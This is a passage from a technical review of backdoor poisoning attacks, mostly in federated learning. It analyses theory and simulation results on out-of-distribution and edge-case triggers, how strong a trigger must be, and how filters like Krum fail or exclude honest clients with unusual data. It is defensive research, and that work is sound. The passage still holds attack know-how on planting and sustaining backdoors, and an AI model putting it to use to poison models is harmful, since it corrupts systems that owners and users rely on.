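Suppose *ρ*, the share of poisoned images, is 0.06, as in Xu and colleagues' standard simulation, and a clean model would never give a particular input the target label. The poisoned model gives that label a probability of 6% if clean and poisoned data are equally dense around the input, and 86% if clean data are a hundred times rarer than poisoned data. If there are no clean data there, the probability is 100%, however small *ρ* is. If the poisoned samples never resemble clean inputs, *q*(*x*) is zero at every clean input and the model's predictions there do not change. Both of the attacker's goals are therefore easier to achieve where clean data are scarce, and an OOD trigger is the limiting case.

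The formula assumes a learner that recovers the exact probabilities. A real network uses internal representations, in which a camel may be close to horses and deer. The clean data then include examples in that region even though they contain no camels. In theory, the attacker has the greatest advantage when an input is missing from the dataset and also far from the clean examples in the model's representations.

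#### How strong the trigger must be

The bounds in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* get worse as the poisoned fraction shrinks, and the paper leaves open whether an attack can succeed when that fraction approaches zero. Peinemann and colleagues' single-sample result shows that it can for the models they study. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates exactly how the fraction of poisoned samples, *π*, and the strength of the trigger, *α*, trade off in a small model whose clean data vary in every direction.

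For a linear classifier, the necessary trigger strength grows as *π*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature, here the square of the input's component in some direction, poisoning turns that feature into a detector for the trigger. The necessary strength then grows only as *π*<sup>−1/4</sup>, and the same hundredfold reduction requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In an experiment based on the handwritten digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is very small for small *π*, on the order of *π*<sup>2</sup>.

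Deep networks learn their own features, so a defender who reasons from linear models will tend to overestimate how much poison an attacker needs. Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies that weak triggers suffice where clean data vary little, which agrees with the density results. They state the opposite at one point in their commentary, but the formula is clear. They also assume, as in the 2023 analysis, that the attacker shifts clean inputs by a fixed amount, so the exponents may not hold for an OOD trigger.

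### From adversarial examples to backdoors

In *Attack of the Tails*, which introduced edge-case triggers, Wang and colleagues prove that backdoors exist wherever adversarial examples do. Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that fool an honestly trained model.

Their first theorem concerns a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Let *D* be the clean examples and *D*<sub>edge</sub> the examples the attacker wants to control. Suppose that for each *x* in *D*<sub>edge</sub> there is an alteration smaller than *ε* that makes the network give the target label. The theorem shows that someone could get the same label for the unaltered *x* by changing the weights of one layer from *W* to *W*′, with no effect on the clean examples. The size of the change lies between two bounds:

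$$\max_{x\in D_{\text{edge}},\,x'\in D}\frac{\lVert W e_x\rVert}{\lVert a(x)-a(x')\rVert}\;\le\;\lVert W-W'\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\sigma}.$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of values that enter the layer when the network processes *x*, and *e*<sub>x</sub> is the amount by which the adversarial alteration changes that list. The number *σ* is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed from all these lists. It is close to zero when one example's list is nearly a combination of the others. (The numerator on the left is the one that follows from the proof. The printed theorem has a slightly different one.)

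The proof sets up one equation per example. For a clean example, the new weights must produce the same output as the old ones. For an attacker's example, they must produce the output that the old weights gave for its adversarial version. Later layers then receive the same input as they would for the adversarial version, so the network returns the target label. The smallest weight change that solves all the equations gives the upper bound. For a given *σ*, the bound grows with the square root of the number of examples in *D*<sub>edge</sub>. Adding examples can also lower *σ*, which raises the bound further.

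The lower bound on the weight change depends on the distance between the attacker's examples and clean examples. If an attacker's example and a clean example are nearly the same as inputs to the layer, the denominator is close to zero and the weights have to change a great deal to separate them. Wang and colleagues take this as indirect support for using edge cases. The proof does not require the examples to be rare or to have a true label, so it also covers OOD inputs, whose greater distance from clean data would make the lower bound smaller. With a low bound, a small change may be enough, but this is not guaranteed.

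The theorem also guarantees a solution to the equations only if the lists *a*(*x*) are linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many inputs as there are examples in *D* and *D*<sub>edge</sub> together. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the final layer of the network that Wang and colleagues trained on it has 512 inputs. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on poisoned samples would find them or that the backdoor would respond to a new picture of the same kind.

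### How hard a backdoor is to find

Wang and colleagues add two propositions about detection. In the first, a defender has the trained network *f* and a reference function *g* that gives the correct output for every input. The defender looks for a backdoor by checking whether *f* and *g* differ on any input. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

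Wang and colleagues show this by translating 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They build a network that outputs zero everywhere unless such an assignment exists. A general method for checking whether a network outputs zero everywhere would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

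This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't match the problem real defenders face. They rarely have a perfect reference function, and they want to find harmful behaviour, whereas any ordinary mistake counts under the proposition as a difference between *f* and *g*. For OOD triggers, the comparison is not well defined, because no correct output exists for a camel.

The second proposition is meant to show that a backdoor can hide in a region so small that searches based on gradients almost never find it. A gradient indicates how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and many search methods follow it step by step. Inputs are lists of *n* numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues define two one-neuron networks,

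$$f(x)=\max\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i-1,\;0\Big),\qquad g(x)=\max\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i-\frac12,\;0\Big).$$

The network *f* outputs zero for every permitted input, while *g* outputs more than zero whenever the sum of the inputs exceeds *n*/2. Outside that region, both outputs and both gradients are zero, so they give a search that starts there no evidence that the networks differ.

The proof contains an error. Wang and colleagues state that the region is exponentially small, and in their appendix they bound its probability by *e*<sup>−n/2</sup>, citing Hoeffding's inequality. But the threshold for the sum, *n*/2, is also its average, so by symmetry the region contains half of all inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum is far from its average, and here the required distance is zero. A search from a random starting point would begin inside the region about half the time.

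A higher threshold repairs the proof. If *g* subtracts 3/4 where it now subtracts 1/2, the two networks differ only when the sum exceeds 3*n*/4, which is *n*/4 above its average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\ge \frac{3n}{4}\Big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2(n/4)^2}{n}\Big)=e^{-n/8}.$$

For *n* = 100, this is about four in a million. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, it is about 10<sup>−167</sup>. But when every input is 1, *f* outputs 0 and *g* outputs 1/4.

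The corrected proposition is true but has little bearing on a sensible search, because a defender does not have to start from uniformly random inputs, which look like television static. In this construction, a single all-white image would reveal the difference. A defender can likewise look for OOD triggers among ordinary pictures.

### Backdoors and natural features

A defender who can inspect the training data must also decide what counts as a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the modified dataset tended to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared in the picture. But the same dataset could have arisen without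 an attack, if people had happened to photograph cats in hats. A detection method that uses only the data must give the same result in both cases.

Some triggers exist even when no attacker has tampered with training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify a picture as "deer". A user could exploit either one as an attacker exploits a planted trigger.

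Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, and OOD triggers violate some common ones. Some defences search for a small trigger, but an OOD trigger is the whole image. Others rely on poisoned samples being separate from clean ones in the model's internal representation, which is more plausible for digits among photographs than for camels among other animals.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), where *g*(*k*) is a model's average performance on examples with that feature after training on *k* of them. Strength is therefore the gain from training on one more such example. They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models on random parts of each. In seven versions, a score based on feature strength ranked a random poisoned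 sample above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, it did so only 61% of the time, little better than chance. That version contained so many poisoned samples that half of them already had the full effect, so adding one more made no difference. Training on smaller parts of the dataset raised the figure to 99%.

None of the eight used an OOD trigger. Such a trigger might well count as a strong feature, since no correctly labelled examples compete with it. But Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, and a model also learns that quickly from a few pictures. A defence that removes the strongest feature could remove the breed as well.

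Their argument is weaker when someone can look at the images, because OOD samples, unlike the cats in hats, have plainly false labels. Knowing what the task covers is itself an assumption about the data, but a developer who has the images can easily apply it. A federated server has to rely on assumptions about the updates instead.

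## Simulations with rare examples of known classes

The theorems in *Attack of the Tails* show that a network's weights can hold a backdoor, but not that ordinary training on poisoned samples would produce one. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether it would, using five simulated federated-learning systems. Their triggers were edge cases, rare inputs that still belonged to one of the model's classes. In the main experiments, only the attacker had edge-case examples.

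| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Edge-case examples | False label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines aircraft | "Truck" |
| Recognise handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Classify larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | A class picked at random |
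| Judge the mood of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predict the next word (Reddit posts) | 80,000 | 100 (10 in the appendix) | Sentences about the city of Athens | An unflattering word |

For the first task, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest aircraft from Google Images and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. They kept 49 for testing and added rotated copies, which gave 784 training images and 196 test images. The other sets were similar in size or smaller; the tweet set had 200 tweets for training and 120 for testing.

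Two of the tasks are weaker tests than the rest. In the Athens task, the attacker had trained on the same sentences used for testing. In the digit task, the target label resembles the trigger, so a clean model might already classify some of the old sevens as ones.

Wang and colleagues picked all the edge cases by hand, so their results can show that some rare inputs make good triggers, but not how many would. The examples in each set also share an obvious feature, such as a livery, a costume or a name, which a model probably learns more easily than a set of unrelated rare inputs.

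### Checking that the examples are rare

Wang and colleagues estimated rarity from a model's internal representation. They ran ordinary digits through a trained classifier and recorded the list of values *z* that enters its final layer for each image. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to these lists, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters, one for each of the *C* classes:

$$p(z)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

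Here *π*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the data in cluster *c*, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the cluster's centre and Σ<sub>c</sub> describes its spread. An image whose *z* lies far from every centre has a low density. Suppose *z* is a single number and there are two clusters of equal size, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The log density is about −1.6 for an image at 3 and about −19.6 for an image at 9.

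The church-record digits had much lower log densities than digits from MNIST, a standard collection. This supports treating them as edge cases, although the published comparison doesn't cover the aircraft, costumes or text. A low density shows that an image is unusual, but not whether it belongs to a known class. A picture of a camel would presumably get a low density, as a rare seven does, so a person has to judge which images are digits.

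### The attacker's clients and their data

Controlling 0.5% to 1% of the clients was enough to plant the backdoors. In the CIFAR-10 task, which had 200 clients, that is one or two. Each round used ten clients, so a single malicious client would take part in one round out of 20 on average. When the attacker took part less often, the backdoor developed more slowly but still appeared if training went on long enough.

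The work needed to control a given percentage of clients depends on how many clients there are. Among the 80,000 Reddit clients, 0.5% to 1% would be 400 to 800 accounts. The simulations cannot show how hard it would be to get control of them, because every client was a dataset on a rented Amazon server. These clients also never lost their connection or ran out of battery, as phones do. Training started from models that were already fairly accurate (77.68% for CIFAR-10), so the results do not cover attacks on a model in its early rounds.

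Wang and colleagues compared wider and narrower versions of the CIFAR-10 network and four sizes of the tweet model. The larger models did better on their main task but were easier to backdoor, which agrees with the theoretical argument that an attacker uses capacity the model doesn't need to fit the clean data.

The malicious clients trained on a mixture of falsely labelled edge cases and correctly labelled ordinary data. In the aircraft task, the backdoor was weak when the mixture contained too few edge cases, presumably because the update then did little to teach the false label and averaging diluted it further. The backdoor was also weak when the client trained on edge cases alone, probably because the client's model then forgot much of the main task and its update conflicted with those from honest clients. Training on edge cases alone also moved the model further from its starting point,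 which makes the update easier for a server to detect.

The appendix reports an exception, a task in which unmixed edge cases produced a slightly stronger backdoor than the mixture did. Wang and colleagues suspected that this backdoor was easy to plant. Even when mixing does not strengthen the backdoor, it makes the update less conspicuous.

### When honest clients hold the same examples

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker 100%, 50% or 10% of the edge-case examples and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The backdoor weakened as the attacker's share shrank, and the researchers believe the honest clients' training on the correct labels erased it.

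For the aircraft, a 50% split would give the attacker 392 images labelled "truck" and the honest clients 392 labelled "aeroplane". At 10%, the attacker would have about 78 images and the honest clients about 706. Reducing the attacker's share therefore removes poisoned samples as well as adding correct ones. Having too few poisoned samples can weaken a backdoor even when no correctly labelled images counter them, so some of the decline may not be due to correction by honest clients.

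The Athens task seems to avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues distributed 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a favourable sentence among the 80,000 clients, and the attacker's data contained 100 copies of the unfavourable one. The backdoor weakened in this task too, which is better evidence that correct examples are partly responsible for the weakening.

When no honest client holds an input, the case that applies is the one where the attacker has 100% of the examples. For an edge case, this can change at any time, since a single new honest client with photographs of Southwest aircraft would begin to correct the model. No client can do the same for a true OOD trigger, because it has no correct label. The dilution result therefore suggests that OOD backdoors should be at least as durable as undiluted edge-case ones.

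That prediction accounts only for direct correction. When honest clients train on other data, they also change parameters that the backdoor depends on, so it can fade even if none of their training examples contradict it. In Neves's simulations on CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor outlasted the OOD one, contrary to the prediction.

### Filters and later retests

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the server could keep the backdoors out. One of the best-known filters is Krum, which prefers updates that have close neighbours. If *n* clients send updates and the server wants to tolerate *f* malicious ones, Krum gives each update Δ<sub>i</sub> the score

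$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

where *N*<sub>i</sub> is the set of the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to it. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while a variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

In the aircraft task, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped an attacker who could only poison data, but in the tweet task only Krum did. Two milder defences, one that shrinks oversized updates and one that replaces the average with a kind of median, slowed the backdoor without preventing it. Attackers who also controlled how their clients trained could get past every defence tested.

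Five years later, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, retested edge-case backdoors in a common framework for comparing attacks and defences. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, a much larger share than in the original study. The attack began after ordinary training and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without poisoning. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client is a different writer. The table compares the average attack success rates of edge cases and a fixed patch over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

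| Dataset and trigger | Success with plain averaging | Success with Krum | Rounds above 50% after the attack, with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edge case | 46.6% | 32.5% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 58.2% | 5.1% | 263 |
| FEMNIST, edge case | 91.6% | 96.5% | 198 |
| FEMNIST, patch | 65.2% | 0.2% | 48 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that the edge-case attack depends on the dataset but generally lasts longer than a patch attack. Their figures only partly support this. Across two datasets and eight ways of combining updates, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer in six cases, the patch lasted longer in eight, and they tied in two. The zero for CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence about fading, because the success rate never rose above 50.5%.

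The result for Krum on FEMNIST is more worrying for defenders, since Krum had been the most reliable filter in the original study. A Multi-Krum detector did no better there. It caught 83.5% of the malicious edge-case updates on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1% on FEMNIST, even though the server was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Discarding the same number of updates at random would have caught about a tenth of them. The malicious updates must have looked more typical than many honest ones, probably because people's handwriting differs so much.

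One rule, called robust learning rate, did reduce the edge-case attack's success rate on FEMNIST to 0.0%. It can reverse the change to a parameter when clients disagree on which direction to move it. However, when Dao and colleagues trained a model with this rule and no attacker, it reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a second large comparison, in which every client took part in every round. Averaged over 17 defences and several training set-ups, the edge-case attack succeeded 59.7% of the time on MNIST and 40.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3% and 74.2% for the patch attack from *BadNets*. They still rank edge cases among the strongest data-poisoning attacks. They found no clear relationship between the success of such attacks and how much the clients' data differed.

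The edge-case attack was also easier to notice than its reputation suggests. Main-task accuracy on MNIST averaged 84.5% under this attack, against 94.2% under the patch attack and 95.1% with no attack. An owner who tracked accuracy would notice a drop that large. Attacks may not need rare examples to succeed, since Herath and colleagues report high success rates for everyday features such as sunglasses under five ways of combining updates.

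### The cost to unusual clients

Krum discards updates that are far from the rest, whatever the reason. Suppose six clients each send a single number. Four ordinary clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an honest client with unusual data sends 3.0, and an attacker sends 3.2. With *f* = 1, each client's score is the sum of the squared distances from its number to the three nearest others. The ordinary clients score between 0.09 and 0.29, the unusual client 6.54 and the attacker 8.06. Krum keeps only the update of 1.1, which has the lowest score, so the unusual client's data have no effect on the model.

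Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one of the honest clients, but only when several clients with Southwest photographs were in the same round and so were neighbours. Another defence, which adds random noise to the combined model, weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy, more for Southwest aircraft than for ordinary ones.

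In a second experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines aircraft, all correctly labelled "aeroplane". An attacker with falsely labelled Southwest photographs took part in 50 consecutive rounds. Krum rejected both the attacker and the WOW client, and the resulting model was poor at recognising WOW aircraft. With no filter, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor.

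To measure the unfairness, Wang and colleagues divided the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data by its highest. If accuracy ranges from 45% to 90% across clients, the ratio is 0.5, and if it is the same for every client, the ratio is 1. The ratio was lower with Krum than without a defence.

Krum keeps one update per round, so even if it chose among 90 clients at random, any given client would have a 57% chance of never being chosen in 50 rounds. Never being chosen is therefore not in itself a sign of unfair treatment. An ordinary client's exclusion matters little, because other clients have similar data. The WOW client was the only one with those aircraft, so excluding it removed them from training altogether. This client was also an extreme case, because the extra photographs made up about half of its data.

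The server cannot solve this problem by analyzing the distances more closely, because a client who correctly labels a rare aircraft and a client who labels it a truck both move the model away from where most clients would move it, and the server sees neither the pictures nor the labels. In practice, the honest client might be someone with old-fashioned handwriting or a hospital whose patients have a rare disease. If such a filter were used against OOD triggers, it would still reject honest clients with unusual data, even though none of them holds the trigger.

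Real hospital data show a similar effect without any attacker. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules for combining updates on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six hospitals or regions. ("Byzantine" clients may send anything.) In the heart-disease dataset, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients had only 0.49 to 0.66 times the influence an equal share would have given it, under the robust rules that work with four hospitals.

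Large hospitals sometimes lost influence too. In a dataset of skin images, the largest centre sent the most unusual updates, and two median-based rules cut its influence to less than half of an equal share. Losing influence did not always mean lower accuracy. In the heart-disease data, taking the median instead of the average raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%.

Centred clipping is a gentler rule that limits how far any update can move the result instead of discarding the update. It lowered average performance by at most 0.2 points on two of the datasets and raised it on the third. But Malkani tested only attacks meant to ruin the model, not backdoors, and a related form of clipping slowed the edge-case backdoor in the 2020 experiments without stopping it.

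Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied a setting where the conflict is sharper. To make the model fairer, some systems give more weight to clients for whom it works badly. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, so a client with twice the loss sends an update twice as large. A filter that rejects large updates may then reject those from the clients the weighting is meant to help. Sun and colleagues developed an alternative that rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from the worst-served clients in their tests.

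Their method requires the server to hold a small trusted dataset, with 20 labelled examples per class in the experiments. From these, the server calculates the update *g*<sub>c</sub> that each class would produce, and then looks for non-negative weights *a*<sub>c</sub> that come closest to reproducing a client's update *v*:

$$\min_{a\ge 0}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{c}a_c\,g_c\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The server first rejects updates whose weights add up to an implausibly large total, then rejects those that no combination of classes reproduces well. A client with an unusual mix of ordinary classes can pass this test even if its update is far from the others. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that each class looks the same at every client. This assumption did not hold for the WOW client, whose aeroplanes looked different from those of the other clients.

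## Simulations with classes and datasets absent from training

The edge cases in *Attack of the Tails* all had a correct label, which an honest client could have supplied. Two studies from 2025 used triggers with no correct label. Neves excluded a whole class of photographs from the honest clients' training data and let the attacker supply it under a false label. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker images from an unrelated dataset. Neves, writing in January, believed that nobody had studied OOD backdoors in federated learning. In September, Xu and colleagues presented the attack as new and did not cite Neves.

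Outside federated learning, the construction is older than both papers. Model owners have used it to mark models as their property. The owner trains the model to give secret labels to a secret set of trigger images. If someone steals the model, the owner can show that the copy gives the same labels, which an unrelated model would be very unlikely to do. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) trained image classifiers on such a trigger set together with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025), the trigger images were abstract pictures unrelated to the task. The 2025 paper credits another early paper with using OOD samples.

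In their own experiments, Ngo and colleagues labelled 200 pictures of house numbers "airplane" and added them to the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Xu and colleagues' attack uses nearly the same ingredients. However, the owner of a watermarked model controls all of its training and checks the mark with the same 200 images, whereas an attacker in federated learning controls only some of the clients and needs the backdoor to respond to new images.

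### A class removed from honest training

Neves divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 simulated clients, of which ten trained in each round. CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, was divided among 500 clients. Each malicious client trained on 512 images, about 205 with the false label and the rest labelled correctly. The attack began after honest training had largely settled and lasted 300 rounds. All clients then behaved honestly for 700 rounds.

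The table gives attack success rates when one malicious client took part in every round of the attack and sent one in ten updates.

| Trigger and false label | Type | Peak | 100 rounds after the attack | 300 rounds after | 600 rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as trucks (CIFAR-10) | In-distribution | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% | 54.7% |
| Southwest aircraft as trucks (CIFAR-10) | Edge case | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
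| Dogs as cats (CIFAR-10) | OOD | 94.7% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| Beds as couches (CIFAR-100) | In-distribution | 98.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 56.8% |
| Camels as clouds (CIFAR-100) | OOD | 98.0% | 73.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% |

The attacker planted all five backdoors, but they lasted for very different lengths of time. On CIFAR-10, the OOD backdoor outlasted the in-distribution one, which Neves attributes to its conflicting less with honest updates. On CIFAR-100, the in-distribution bed backdoor outlasted the OOD camel backdoor, even though honest clients kept training on correctly labelled beds and had no camel data to correct the other backdoor. Neves attributes this to the difficulty of teaching a model to classify camels as clouds.

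The similarity between the trigger and the target class therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether honest clients hold the trigger class. These runs cannot separate the two effects, because the false label for dogs was "truck" when honest clients had pictures of dogs and "cat" when they did not. A controlled comparison would keep the false label the same and change only whether honest clients had pictures of dogs.

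#### Attackers who take part less often

Neves also let the server choose clients at random, so the attacker was absent from most rounds. With 1% of the clients malicious, at least one took part in about 30 of the 300 attack rounds. The dog backdoor still peaked at 96.3% and stood at 87.7% after 600 honest rounds. The camel backdoor again peaked at 98.0% and fell to 34.4%. These figures are close to those for an attacker present in every round, but the in-distribution backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.3% instead of 54.7%.

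In the most restricted test, the attacker controlled one client out of 1,000. Neves extended the attack on CIFAR-10 to 1,000 rounds, and the server chose the malicious client about 15 times, compared with the ten expected by chance. Each appearance raised the success rate a little, and the honest rounds in between lowered it, most of all for the in-distribution trigger. By the end of the attack, success rates for the three types ranged from 79% to 97%.

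Neves simulated 20 institutions, four of them malicious, with 1,024 images each and all taking part in every round. The edge-case and OOD backdoors both passed a 90% success rate. Whether a real attacker could control that share of the clients depends on who is allowed to join the training.

### What a clean model does with the same images

The success rates for dogs labelled as cats overstate the attack's effect, because Neves notes that in several cases the rate was already above 60% when the attack began. A clean model is likely to label a dog as a cat, since cat is the most similar of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Neves also found it easier to make the model label ships as planes than horses as cars.

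The best evidence comes from runs in which the server's filter happened to reject every malicious update, so the attacker had no direct influence on the models. One of these models still labelled about 65% of dogs as cats in the rounds after the attack, and had briefly reached 80.5% before that. With a different attack, the same filter kept rejecting the malicious updates for all three types of trigger. Afterwards, the success rate was 0% for the in-distribution trigger, about 2% for the edge-case trigger and about 66% for the OOD trigger.

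An attacker could therefore get most of the dog result by doing nothing. A rough correction is to count only the images that a clean model would have labelled differently. If *s* is the success rate after the attack and *b* is the clean model's rate for the same label, the share of those images that the attack converted is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b},$$

provided that the attack leaves alone the images that already had the target label. For dogs 600 rounds after the attack, *s* is 0.87 and *b* about 0.66, so the share is 0.21 / 0.34, or 62%. The table compares this with the other two triggers on CIFAR-10, again for an attacker present in every attack round.

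| Trigger | 300 rounds after, corrected | 600 rounds after, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs as trucks (in-distribution) | 84% | 55% |
| Southwest aircraft as trucks (edge case) | 98% | 96% |
| Dogs as cats (OOD) | 77% | 62% |

On this measure, the OOD backdoor was not clearly more durable than the in-distribution one. Its advantage was larger when only 1% of clients were malicious, at 64% against 33% for the in-distribution backdoor after 600 rounds. The correction is approximate because the clean rates come from runs with a filter that also discarded some honest updates.

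The clean rate may also explain why, in Neves's figures, the success rate for dogs was 96.3% a hundred rounds after the attack, above its listed peak of 94.7%. If the listed peak covers only the attack itself, the rate rose slightly after the attacker stopped. That would be strange if honest training were erasing the behaviour, but less so if honest training largely produces it anyway.

Neves concludes that such errors may be intrinsically hard to prevent. This is true in the sense that removing malicious updates cannot make a model better than honest training would have. But a mistake that a clean model also makes is not a backdoor, since no attacker trained it in. To fix it, the owner has to train the model on pictures of dogs or have the system reject them.

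Camels labelled as clouds make a better test. Neves gives no success rate on a clean model for this pair, but such a model would presumably mistake most camels for other animals, so the attack probably caused nearly all of the 98.0% success rate. This backdoor also faded fastest. Honest training tends to return a model to its clean behaviour, and the camel success rate had further to fall because its clean level is presumably close to zero, compared with about 66% for dogs.

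### A foreign dataset as the trigger

Xu and colleagues chose a trigger that has much less in common with the model's task. The clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the attacker's OOD data were handwritten digits from MNIST. In the standard simulation, all 20 clients took part in every round. Four were malicious, and each replaced 30% of its photographs with digits. If the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 are divided evenly, that is 750 of each malicious client's 2,500. The malicious clients gave every digit the same target label, such as "aeroplane", regardless of which number it showed.

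Xu and colleagues measured success on MNIST test images. They ran the same test on a model from which an ideal filter had excluded all malicious updates. This gives the clean rate missing from most of Neves's comparisons.

| Main task and clients | Malicious clients | Success without a defence | Success with all malicious updates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | 20% | 99.03% | 5.86% |
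| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | 45% | 99.96% | 10.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | 20% | 97.63% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | 45% | 98.94% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients with similar data | 20% | 99.92% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients with non-IID data | 20% | 100.00% | 4.57% |

In the runs with 100 clients, the server picked 20 for each round. All the success rates come from a refined version of the attack, and Xu and colleagues don't report the plain version's success rate without a defense. They developed the refinement to get past filters, so it may be unnecessary when there is no filter.

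These results are much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor than the dog results. In the first row, the attack converted about 99% of the digits that the clean model would have labelled differently. It barely affected accuracy on the main task, CIFAR-10, which was 91.80% against 91.93% for a clean model. When the ideal filter removed the four malicious clients, accuracy was only 91.13%, because those clients also held ordinary photographs that helped the model, so an owner who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the backdoored model.

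#### Why the clean rate is low for digits

A clean model called two-thirds of dogs cats but gave the target label to at most about a tenth of the digits. Work on how networks treat unfamiliar inputs helps explain the difference. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as its inputs move further from the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without looking at the input at all,

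$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i),$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> are the *N* training labels and 𝓛 is the loss function. For an ordinary classifier, *f*\* is the list of class frequencies in the training data. If half the training images are cats, 30% are birds and 20% are frogs, the network's output for a very strange image would tend towards probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

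Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, then adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training. A very unfamiliar image contains little of these patterns, so the product shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. For example, a network trained on cats responds strongly to a dog's fur, ears and eyes, but a white 7 on a black background has none of these features. They observed the drift in tests on eight datasets, mostly with distorted or redrawn versions of known classes, but also found exceptions, such as adversarial examples.

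For CIFAR-10, the constant is 10% for every class, which is close to some of the clean rates in the table. But the match is less informative than it looks, because the success rate is based on predicted labels, not probabilities. Suppose a clean model gives every digit a probability of 11% for "frog" and about 9.9% for each other class. It would label every digit "frog" even though the probabilities are almost equal. The clean success rate would then be 100% if the attacker's target was "frog" and 0% for any other target.

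Something like this must have happened on CIFAR-100. If the clean model had spread its labels evenly over 100 classes, it would have given about 1% of the digits the target label. The measured rate was 0.00%, so the model must have assigned the digits mostly to other classes. *Coward* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in federated learning, describes a similar bias, in which networks assign OOD inputs to arbitrary classes, often with high confidence. The bias interfered with a detection method that used handwritten characters as unfamiliar inputs for a CIFAR-10 model.

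Kang and colleagues and *Coward* disagree about how confident a network is on unfamiliar inputs, but the labels it assigns could be very uneven under either account. Xu and colleagues' clean rates therefore apply only to the target labels they used. With another target, a clean model might already have given many of the digits that label, as happened with dogs and cats. A complete comparison would include how often the clean model assigns each label to the OOD images.

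### Fading and recovery

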